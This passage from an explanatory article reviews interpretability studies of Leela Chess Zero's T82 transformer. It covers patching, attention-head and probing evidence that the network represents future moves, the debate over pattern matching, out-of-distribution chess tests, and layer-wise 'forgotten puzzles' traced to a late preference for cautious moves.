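On the other hand, the visit-count target gives extra weight to the positions where look-ahead should help most. If the search divides its visits equally between two moves and the network gives them 60% and 40%, the cross-entropy is only 0.02 above its minimum. In the sacrifice example, it is about 2.4 above its minimum. Anthony and colleagues measured a benefit from this property in Hex by comparing networks trained on the full visit shares with networks trained on only the most visited move. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the networks trained on visit shares were about 50 Elo points stronger, equivalent to winning roughly 57% of games against the others.

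How much this helps depends on how often sharp positions occur in the training games. Sandmann and colleagues studied thousands of puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong. They think most of these positions never came up in training, although the training search would have put about 93% of its visits on the right move. So even when the search would provide a good target, the network can still rely on patterns that suit more common positions.

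### How the studied Leela network learned

Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues examined a network called T82-768x15x24h. According to Jenner and colleagues, an earlier Leela model played games with tree search, and this network learned from the stored results rather than from searches it guided itself. This is supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, as in image recognition.

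As in AlphaZero, the policy head was trained to match the visit shares and the value head to match the game result. A third head predicts how many moves remain in the game. Jenner and colleagues consider the objective similar to that of ordinary AlphaZero training, since both train the network to match the output of a search. But these searches started from the earlier model's outputs. The new network's own searches were not part of its training, so they could not correct the mistake when both models underrated a move.

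Those searches varied in length because Leela checked every 100 visits whether further simulations were still changing the visit shares, and stopped when the change became very small. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the same procedure on their puzzles, a typical search took between 800 and 900 visits, close to AlphaZero's 800. The settings also made Leela try almost every legal move at the root at least once, even unlikely sacrifices.

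The original network's input includes the previous seven positions, which made it hard to alter a position slightly and compare the results. Before their experiments, Jenner and colleagues trained the network a little more, until it behaved the same without this history. The adjusted network was as strong as the original, and the parts they had already interpreted seemed to work as before. Sandmann and colleagues used the original network with its history for most of their experiments and found the same look-ahead mechanisms, so the extra training is unlikely to have created them.

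This network was trained to match a tree search, whereas the 2019 paragraph is about tree search sharing the work with the network. A network could learn to look ahead by matching a search, even if sharing the work with one reduced its need to. The same is true of chess networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations, because those also come from a search.

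## Does Leela's network represent moves it has not yet made?

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the T82 network looks ahead or only recognises patterns. They gave it one position at a time and altered small parts of its computation to see which parts affected its choice of move. If the choice depends on a representation of a later move, the strong reading of the 2019 suggestion is wrong.

### One token per square

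T82 has 15 layers and 109 million parameters (adjustable weights), about the same size as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. Initially, each list encodes what is on the square and which other squares some type of piece could reach from it in one move. The input always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn chess separately for White and Black.

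The squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each layer and 360 in the whole network. Each head computes a 64×64 table of weights that set how much information each square takes from each of the others, for a total of about 1.5 million weights across all heads. Every square can draw on the whole board, whereas in most language models a word can draw only on the words before it.

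After the last layer, the policy head scores a move from the lists of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that the middle layers might store information about *later* moves on the squares of those moves. The architecture doesn't require this, and if the network instead spread information about a rook move over the whole board, the experiments below would have found little.

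*Chessformer* (2026) reports that chess information tends to stay on the relevant squares in MAIA-3, another transformer with one token per square. The study used a cross-layer transcoder, which breaks a network's internal values down into simpler features. Many of the features responded to tactics such as forks and pins, and they were most active on the squares involved.

### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

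A player can choose many chess moves on general principles, so random positions are a poor test for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In all the puzzles they used, this line was at least three moves long.

Their first results on such puzzles were noisy, and the effects were often small. In a post about the project, Jenner puts this down to puzzles that pattern matching could solve quite easily. The solution was to bring in a much weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters, and to keep a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

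- The weak network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the moves that the player has to find.
- T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's first reply.

The first test removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. The second is there because nobody would know which future moves to look for in a puzzle that T82 gets wrong, since there are many wrong lines and only one right one. The third makes the continuation predictable: if the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one came. (Cruz, who later reused the data, gives the weak network's thresholds as 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply.)

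About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them after seeing later results, so they weren't picking puzzles that showed the effect. But the sample is still very unusual. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent is taking a piece the player sacrificed.

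In the first version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof". A sample like this can support little more than that, because it can show that the network sometimes looks ahead but not how often. Jenner has also observed informally that these mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and adds that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

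### Changing the information on one square

The paper's running example is the knight sacrifice described earlier. The target square of the first move is g6, where a pawn takes the knight, and the target square of the third move is h4, where White's rook moves from d4 to give checkmate.

Activation patching tests whether the knight move depends on information stored on h4. The researchers run the network once on the original position and once on a "corrupted" position with one small change. They then repeat the first run, but at one layer they replace the list of numbers for one square with the same square's list from the second run, and the remaining layers continue from there. If the network now gives the right move a much lower probability, the original list must have held information that the choice depended on.

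Patching depends on a well-chosen corrupted position. If it differs too much from the original, nearly every internal value differs as well, and patching has an effect almost everywhere. Jenner and colleagues wanted a change that ruins the best move for a reason that is hard to see. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it cut T82's probability for the right move to below 10% while barely changing how the weak network rated that move.

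They also discarded changes that made the position noticeably better for the player. For example, if a change lets the player take the opponent's queen, the original move becomes worse only because taking the queen is better. They then picked the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

The change in the example puts a piece on h6, between the rook on h4 and the black king, so the rook no longer gives mate. The knight can still go to g6 and the pawn can still take it, but White now loses the knight for nothing.

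Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, which for a probability $p$ is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and a fall of 1 takes it to about 27%.

Patching different squares in the example shows where the important information is at each stage. In an early layer, h6 matters most, as expected, because it's the only square where the two inputs differ. In late layers, g6 matters most, also as expected, because the policy head uses the list for g6 to score the knight move. More surprisingly, h4 matters most in the middle layers. The input for h4 is the same in both positions, so its list can differ between the two runs only because earlier layers have brought information there from other squares.

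The same thing happens across the whole set of puzzles. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Jenner and colleagues then excluded the corrupted square and the two target squares, and took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These effects averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it sets the effect of one square against the largest of 61.

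The effects vary a lot around the average. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview for the AXRP podcast, Jenner told Filan that the effects are often large where they occur, but that some puzzles show no effect at all. Where the effects are large, small interventions cut a probability of 50% or 60% to 10% or less. The team looked at some of the puzzles with no effect by hand and thought they could explain each one, but Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers.

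The opponent's reply does not show up in the same way. Patching the square it lands on has little effect, even when the first move lands on a different square. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, so the network may have little to work out. Hiding the opponent's best reply also may not make the network rate the first move any lower.

### From the future move back to the present one

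The score of the knight move doesn't depend directly on h4, so if the network uses the information it has stored there, that information has to reach g6. Only attention heads can carry information between squares, so Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time. L12H12, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, had by far the largest average effect.

In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12 gives the largest of its 4,096 attention weights to the connection from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The head's position in layer 12 fits the patching results, where the third move's square matters around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square matters more after layer 12.

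They tested this by setting that one weight, out of 1.5 million in the network, to zero, a method called ablation. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or lower. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the same attention head to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, ablating the one weight had an effect below 1.5, so either the network has other routes for the same information or it often doesn't need it.

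The head's role also seems to be tied to sacrifices. When Jenner and colleagues looked separately at the 17% of puzzles in which the first two moves have different target squares, the single weight mattered less than the other 4,095 together. The other experiments also gave weaker results on these puzzles, but in the same direction.

Another group of heads seems to help the network determine what a piece will do after it has moved. Jenner and colleagues looked at attention patterns in random positions and found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 for a bishop and 29 for a rook. A rook head, for instance, links each square mainly to the squares a rook could reach from it. The network's input includes some of this geometry, but not which type of piece can make which move.

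These heads could represent only what the pieces attack now. To test whether they also represent future moves, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that moves there. In the example, this would mean cutting the links from h4 in the rook heads. They kept the link from h4 to d4, the rook's starting square, so that the network could still use information about the rook move itself, but not about what the rook does on h4.

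This experiment used puzzles whose principal variation is longer than three moves, so that there was something left to work out after the third. The log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other types of piece had little effect, as did blocking a random square. If the network represented only that h4 is an important square, the effect would be unlikely to depend so much on the type of piece that will move there.

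These findings don't describe an algorithm. The piece-movement heads probably have many simpler uses, other heads may also carry information back to the first move, and Jenner and colleagues don't know how the network finds the third move. Leela has an unusual component, called smolgen, that makes this harder to work out. It uses information from the entire board to adjust a head's weights before they are final, so the lists for two squares don't fully explain why the head links them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) similarly describes the evidence for look-ahead as confined to specific attention heads.

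Jenner told Filan that the interventions need some interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead. The argument is that the effects are large exactly where look-ahead would produce them, and that the team could think of no other explanation. Critics have since proposed that recognising multi-move patterns could also produce these effects.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The probe has the opposite strengths. It is plainly about a future move, but it doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Jenner and colleagues modelled it on L12H12. It takes the first move's target square $t_1$, which anyone can read from the network's output, and gives every square $y$ a probability of being the third move's target square $t_3$. Leaving out a constant, the formula is

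$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1}\right)$$

where $h_y$ is the network's list of 768 numbers for square $y$. The matrices $U$ and $V$ are the only parts that training adjusts, and each one reduces a list of 768 numbers to 32. The probe multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a high score when they match well. The softmax function then turns the 64 scores into probabilities. An attention head compares squares in nearly the same way, so the probe can do little that a single head could not.

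Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% after layer 12. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and it reached 15% accuracy. A blind guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, but the probe can do better because even a random network passes on some information about where the pieces stand. The gap between 15% and 92% shows that the higher accuracy comes mostly from what the network learned in training, not from the probe.

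The 92% applies to puzzles in which the third move is predictable and the network would find it if it got there. Jenner also told Filan that he would be wary of any claim about how the network works if the probe were the only evidence. The team tried removing from the network whatever the probe detects. This often harmed the network's play, but so did similar random changes, so little follows from the result. It would be more convincing to insert a *different* future move and see the network change its present move to suit, but the team has no such result.

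The three experiments support each other. The probe shows that the third move can be read from the network, and patching and ablation show that the choice of the first move depends on information held on the third move's square. Jenner and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the interventions and measured the value head's win probability instead of the policy. They had expected this because the two heads share almost all of the network.

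### Five and seven moves ahead

Jenner and colleagues stopped at the third move, which is the player's second turn. Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same network and methods. Cruz reused the original puzzles for the fifth move but built a new set of about 2,200 for the seventh, using a looser filter because few puzzles are that long.

Cruz suspected that the network handles different kinds of puzzle differently, and that averaging over all of them would hide the differences. Cruz therefore labelled each puzzle by the squares its moves land on. The first square gets the number 1, each new square gets the next number, and a repeated square keeps its number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4. A puzzle whose three moves land on three different squares is a 123.

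The effect of patching a future move's square depended heavily on how that move relates to the two before it. In the table, A, B and C are the target squares of a player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

| Pattern | What happens | Example with five moves | Effect of patching the last move's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent takes the piece that just moved, and the player moves somewhere else | 11223 | Strong |
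| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | 11233 | Weak |

The same order holds for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. Cruz does not explain why captures of the ACC type have so little effect. Perhaps taking back on the square where the opponent has just captured is such a common response that the network hardly needs to represent it.

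Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence is much weaker for later moves. Patching the fifth move's square has a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, while the effect for the seventh move's square is small. A probe for the seventh move also does only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz describes the seventh move as probably the limit of how far ahead the network can look.

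The results for attention head L12H12 are more informative than the look-ahead distance. In 11223 and 11234 puzzles, the head carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first, and in a few types of seven-move puzzle it does so from the seventh. It responds to a pattern such as AAC whether the pattern covers moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. This points to a more general mechanism, since separate memorised tricks for each distance would not need to share a head. There are exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where the head should respond mainly to the fifth move under Cruz's hypothesis but responds to the third.

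Other heads play similar roles in other types of puzzle. L12H12 matters most in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active when there is no mate and seems to matter only in longer puzzles. In three-move puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. If the network looks ahead in those puzzles, it must either spread the computation over many components or do it in a way these methods don't detect.

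Cruz's probes also identify the target squares of both sides' moves in 12345 puzzles with high accuracy, so the network holds information about the opponent's replies even though patching those replies' squares has little direct effect. The probes are less accurate on the fourth move of the line (the opponent's second reply) than on the fifth (the player's). This would be strange if the network worked through a line one move at a time, so it may not build its lines in order.

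### Does the network compare two lines?

A network can look ahead by following a single line of moves, but search requires comparing lines. Jenner and colleagues tested only positions with one clearly best line, which they list among the main limits of their study. Jenner strongly suspects that the network sometimes compares lines, but points out that it wouldn't have to. It could examine one promising line and, if that fails, fall back on some safe move without looking further.

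The team tried a few positions in which either of two first moves starts a winning attack. When they intervened on one of the moves, the value head still rated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the rating fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This would happen if the network took the better of two options, which is the basic operation of a search. But it might also happen if the rating was so close to certainty that one intervention barely changed it, while two together lowered it substantially. Jenner told Filan that they tried this on only a few puzzles and never turned it into a proper experiment, because suitable positions are hard to find automatically.

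Cruz started with the full Lichess collection of just over four million puzzles and kept only those in which T82 gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and at least 70% to the second and third moves of each line. One of the two lines had to be the correct solution. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, so that patching could tell them apart, and Cruz excluded checkmates because the network treats them differently. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions, and the main results come from four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

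The corrupted positions in this test made both first moves bad. Patching the first move's square in one line made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected. Patching the third move's square, which removes information about how the line continues, often had the same effect.

This is good evidence that the network represents two lines in the same pass and that each first move depends on its own continuation. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because the policy's probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the first moves of lines A and B have probabilities of 45% each and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers the logit (the raw score) of B's first move by 1 and changes nothing else, A's first move rises to 63% and B's falls to 23%. The network could therefore score each line separately, with neither affecting the other until the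 final step turns scores into probabilities.

The behaviour of L12H12 fits that description. In puzzles where both lines have the AAC pattern, the head carries information from the third move to the first within each line, and hardly any between the lines. Whether this counts as search depends on how much comparison a search must involve. Scoring two options by their consequences and preferring the higher score is a simple form of search. But a tree search also uses results from one line to decide how much more effort to spend on another, and Cruz's test doesn't measure that.

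The head does link the two lines in some positions with two ways to force mate. The Lichess collection had no 112 puzzles in which the network's top two moves both led to mate on the third move, so Cruz composed a few by hand. In these, L12H12 also connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other. But the network sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions, and Cruz suggests that such positions may never have appeared in its training.

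Cruz says that the results cannot settle whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. They leave even more doubt about whether it is a mesa-optimizer as the 2019 paper defines the term, because that also requires an explicit objective, which Jenner and colleagues did not look for. Jenner expects any search in Leela to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and thinks it quite unlikely that the network contains a general search that someone could use for a different goal.

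## How much of the network's play comes from look-ahead?

When Jenner and colleagues announced their results, one reader objected that Leela's network might only recognise patterns that extend over several moves. The reader accepted that information on the third move's square matters, but thought such pattern recognition could explain why.

The network could first learn that the knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a white rook can reach the h-file. The sacrifice sometimes fails, so training would then add exceptions. For example, a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, and a black knight on g2 guards h4, where the rook has to give mate. A network that had learned many such conditions would need information about h4, so patching h4 would disrupt its choice of move, just as it would in a network that looked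 ahead.

The two explanations make different predictions about new positions. Look-ahead here means a general procedure for predicting moves, following them, and judging the position at the end. A network that uses it could find the bishop's block even if no training game had contained one. A network that relies on patterns would need examples of the block in its training games, and it would miss any tactic that never came up in them.

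Jenner replied that the difference is one of degree. A network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, or for the mirror image as well. It could also learn that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture any piece that lands on g6, because the capture opens the h-file. Learning increasingly general rules like this leads gradually to something like a general algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle of this range, partly because the same attention head carries information back from future moves in many kinds of position. The reader didn't insist on a sharp boundary, but answered that some networks in this range would plainly be doing pattern recognition and would still produce the published results.

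Jenner and the reader also discussed an experiment that might answer this question. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but the mate-prediction examples would leave out one type of tactic. A network that looks ahead could still predict those mates by following its own moves to the end. The reader expected the network to fail, while Jenner expected it to succeed if the missing tactic was narrow and was unsure about broad ones, such as all back-rank mates.

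### A test on composed problems

The reader then tried something similar with Leela's existing network, comparing its two outputs. If the policy head picks the first move of a mating line because the network has found the mate, the value head should give White a high chance of winning. If the policy head has only matched a pattern, the value head might rate the position as unclear or even lost.

Composed chess problems suit this test because their composers make the solution hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. The reader collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German chess composition association. After the reader removed problems with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, 54,424 remained. In many of them, White is so far ahead that several moves win and the task is only to mate quickly, which Leela was never trained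 to do. Only 1,895 had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were mates in fewer than ten moves.

The network chose the right first move in just over half of the 1,895 problems. It solved long mates more often than short ones, although a player who calculates should find long mates harder. Its estimate of White's winning chances averaged about 40% in the mates it solved, however long they were, and about 30% in those it missed. Material made a bigger difference to the estimate, which fell to about zero in solved problems where White was far behind in pieces, even though White was winning.

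The reader concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's skill, but admitted that the results also fit a mix of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

The finding about long mates is weaker than it looks. Problem composers count only the winner's moves, while the Leela studies count both players' moves. A mate in eight is therefore fifteen moves long by the studies' count, and Cruz found only faint signs of look-ahead to the seventh. Even a network that looks ahead in short mates would need some other way to find the first move of a long one. The reader also suspected that short mates have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to put the surprise. If so, a mate's length is a poor measure of how hard its first move is to find.

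Replying about the 40%, Jenner suggested that the problems may be so hard that the network often picks the right first move because it looks natural, without working out why it wins. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles in which a much weaker network also found the first move. The reader had considered a similar filter, but expected critics to say that a stronger network would naturally fail puzzles chosen because a weak one failed them.

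Jenner and the reader disagreed less by the end. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But Jenner rejected the claim that this test had ruled out a larger role. The reader was arguing mainly against deliberate search through possible outcomes, which Jenner and colleagues had never claimed to find.

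### Positions left out of training

If the reader's objection is right, a network should struggle with positions unlike any in its training data. This is hard to check for Leela because its training games are so numerous and varied. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own network so that they could control which positions it learned from.

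Their transformer has 270 million parameters and learned to copy Stockfish's moves in more than 500 million positions from Lichess games. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as those where one side has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on even less familiar ones.

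| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | – |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Starting positions with a shuffled back row | 96.5% | 22.7% | – |
| Boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

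The network solved nearly as many puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces as ordinary puzzles. This is evidence against a rigid form of the pattern explanation, in which the network needs training examples of every arrangement of pieces. But the test is milder than removing a whole type of tactic from the training data, because adding a third queen in one corner of the board can leave a familiar mating pattern intact in another.

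All four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king. In one, the network tried to give mate with a queen that was shielding its king from the opposing queen. A player who looked at the position after that move would see that the move was illegal.

Agreement with Stockfish fell much further in the other unfamiliar positions. This is partly because a puzzle has one clearly best move, while a starting position has several good ones and Stockfish's choice among them is somewhat arbitrary. That explains less of the drop on the boards full of knights, where the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 14% of the time. With dozens of legal moves, that may not be much better than guessing.

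Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Against the people and programs it met on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same (1550 and 1571). The researchers suggest that Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, while people depend on remembered openings and patterns and so, like the network, play worse in Chess960.

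The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. It still won 107 of its 500 games, and did better as Black, whose goal was unfamiliar, than as White. Its knowledge of how pieces move and capture carried over better than its strategy did.

This network never trained on the output of Leela's tree search, and the tests cover only the moves it chose. Flexible patterns could explain the good results just as well as look-ahead could. The weak results don't rule out look-ahead, since a network may look ahead correctly and then choose a different move.

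### A policy from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues found that this happens in Leela. They first worked out which move the T82 network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer.

Each layer has two steps. In the attention step $A$, the squares exchange information. In the feed-forward step $F$, the network processes each square separately. The result of each step is added to what was there before:

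$$h' = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha h + A(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha h' + F(h'))$$

Here $h$ is the network's list of numbers for each square, LN is a normalisation that rescales the numbers, and $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. Because each step only adds to the earlier contents, the lists in the middle of the network have roughly the same format as the policy head's usual input at the end. Reading an output from them this way is called the logit lens.

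To get a policy from layer 9, for example, Sandmann and colleagues set $A$ and $F$ to zero in every later layer, keep the rescaling, and pass the result to the normal policy head. This requires no new training. Some other versions of the technique train an extra component to reproduce the network's final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study.

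They then held a tournament between the policies from different layers, with each pair playing 400 games. The layers are numbered from 0, and the full network includes layer 14.

| Policy taken from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

The rating rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes for several layers, and then gains more than 1,100 points in the last three. The tournament can't show how many of those points come from look-ahead. Information from the third move's square does reach the first move's square in the last three layers, but these layers also change the ranking of moves in ordinary positions, which decide much of a game. The intermediate policies may also look weaker than they are, because the network never had to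 produce a good move from its middle layers.

The preferred move can change from layer to layer, and until about layer 12 the intermediate policies' ranking of the moves has little in common with the final one. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and giving mate with a rook. The input stage favours queen moves, and the first few layers favour captures. The knight sacrifice first ranks highest at layer 6. A queen check that loses the queen overtakes it at layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move leads at layer 12 with a probability of 52%. The sacrifice then regains the lead, with 49% at layer 13 and 88% in the final output.

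### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

Sometimes the right move ranks first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and 23,601 puzzles that the final network solves. They also required the network to find all the player's later moves after being given the first, so the failures aren't caused by difficulty with the rest of the solution.

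In one forgotten puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen with a capture on f1 and force mate in two. The capture has a probability of 46% after layer 0 and 88% after layer 12. It then falls to 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the final output, where the network's first choice is to retreat the queen to c8. According to Stockfish, every move except the sacrifice leaves Black losing by the equivalent of at least four pawns.

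Most of the forgotten solutions are of this type. About 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaces the right move with one that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which need very little look-ahead.

An intermediate layer can also select the right move without looking ahead. In the example, layer 0 gives almost all of its probability to captures, and the winning move happens to be a capture. Sandmann and colleagues therefore had to check for look-ahead in these puzzles before concluding that the network had computed the solution and then discarded it.

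Repeating the earlier patching, ablation and probing experiments gave similar results, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Look-ahead counted as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By that standard, it was present in 86% of the 5,597 puzzles usable for this test. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the solved puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, removing the single attention weight that links the third move's square to the first reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

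This shows that look-ahead still affects the small probability left on the right move, but not that look-ahead ranked the move first in the earlier layer. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues removed the same weight from attention head L12H12 and read the policy at layer 13, just before the final layer. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first at that layer.

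| Weights removed | Right move no longer first |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

Removing both L12H12 and L13H3, a head that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, has a larger effect than removing L12H12 alone, because L13H3 partly makes up for the loss of L12H12. The figures are lower bounds, because the same information may also reach the first move's square by other routes. But the right move often had only a narrow lead at layer 13, so a modest disturbance could move it out of first place.

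Dropping the requirement that look-ahead be present gives 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the right move ranks first at layer 13. Removing both weights moves it out of first place in 32% of them, or about 1,200 puzzles, while removing the largest other weight in each head does so in 8%. This is good evidence that the network can find a line by look-ahead and still not play it. It's less clear how many forgotten puzzles this explains. In many of the others, the intermediate layer may have found the move through a simple preference for captures or checks.

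### A preference for cautious moves

In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranks the right move first after the last attention step, so it switches to a wrong move late, when only one feed-forward step remains. That step can't bring in information from other squares, but it can change how strongly the policy head responds to the information already present.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong when a sacrifice wins. To measure this preference, they used parts of the hand-written evaluation formula in Stockfish 8, which has separate terms for things like king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated

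$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m) \, \Delta c_m$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at that layer and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the term. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 0.4, the result is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4, or +0.02.

In 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the network's early and middle layers gave more weight to attacking the opponent's king and creating threats, while the late layers gave more to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

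A shift that coincides with the mistakes might not cause them, so the researchers also tried to reverse it. They found the direction of change in the network's internal values that would most increase its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the values for all 64 squares in the opposite direction at layer 13 by a large amount, about half the values' average size.

With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers hadn't tuned the push to these puzzles; they had chosen its type and strength on a separate set of 10,000. On that set, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, as the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random pushes had much less effect.

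Steering the network away from caution might simply make it play more captures, checks and sacrifices, which are often right in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that terms which distinguish these moves did tend to work better for steering. But three of the four safety terms, including the opponent's threats, worked better than this relationship predicted, and the fourth, the network's own king safety, worked only slightly better.

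With steering, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering therefore does more than uncover solutions the network had already found, so the 71.7% doesn't measure how often look-ahead had succeeded. It does show that a preference for caution is strong enough to change the move in most of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't know exactly how the network implements this preference.

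A push at layer 2 worked almost as well. In the forgotten puzzles it rescued, the intermediate policies stayed close to normal, and about three-quarters of the improvement appeared in the final layer. This suggests the push mostly weakened the late change rather than helping the network find better moves.

Four other Leela networks of different sizes also have forgotten puzzles. The patching and steering experiments, though, cover only T82.

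### Is the training target to blame?

The network's preference for quiet moves in the forgotten puzzles does not come from the tree search it was trained to match. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training games on each of these puzzles, the right move received an average of 93.1% of the visits, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

They also compared the policies from layer 13 and the final layer with this target, using the cross-entropy loss from training.

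| Puzzles | Loss at layer 13 | Loss in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 1.72 | 2.22 |
| Solved | 1.03 | 0.52 |

The final layer increases the loss on forgotten puzzles but halves it on solved ones. Training reduces the average loss over the training positions, so it can produce a final layer that helps in common positions but hurts in rare ones.

### What the value head adds

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move the network prefers. But this comparison requires a separate forward pass for each position. In the starting position, the value head gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the right move. For solved puzzles, the averages are 63.0% before the move and 88.6% after it.

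Sandmann and colleagues explain the lower figures with the Bellman equation, a standard result about how values in a game fit together. If a player chooses moves with probabilities $\pi(m)$, the value of the position is

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m) \, V(s_m)$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, seen from the same player's side. Applied to the forgotten puzzles, this gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. More than half of it comes from the right move, which has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to a winning chance of about 76%.

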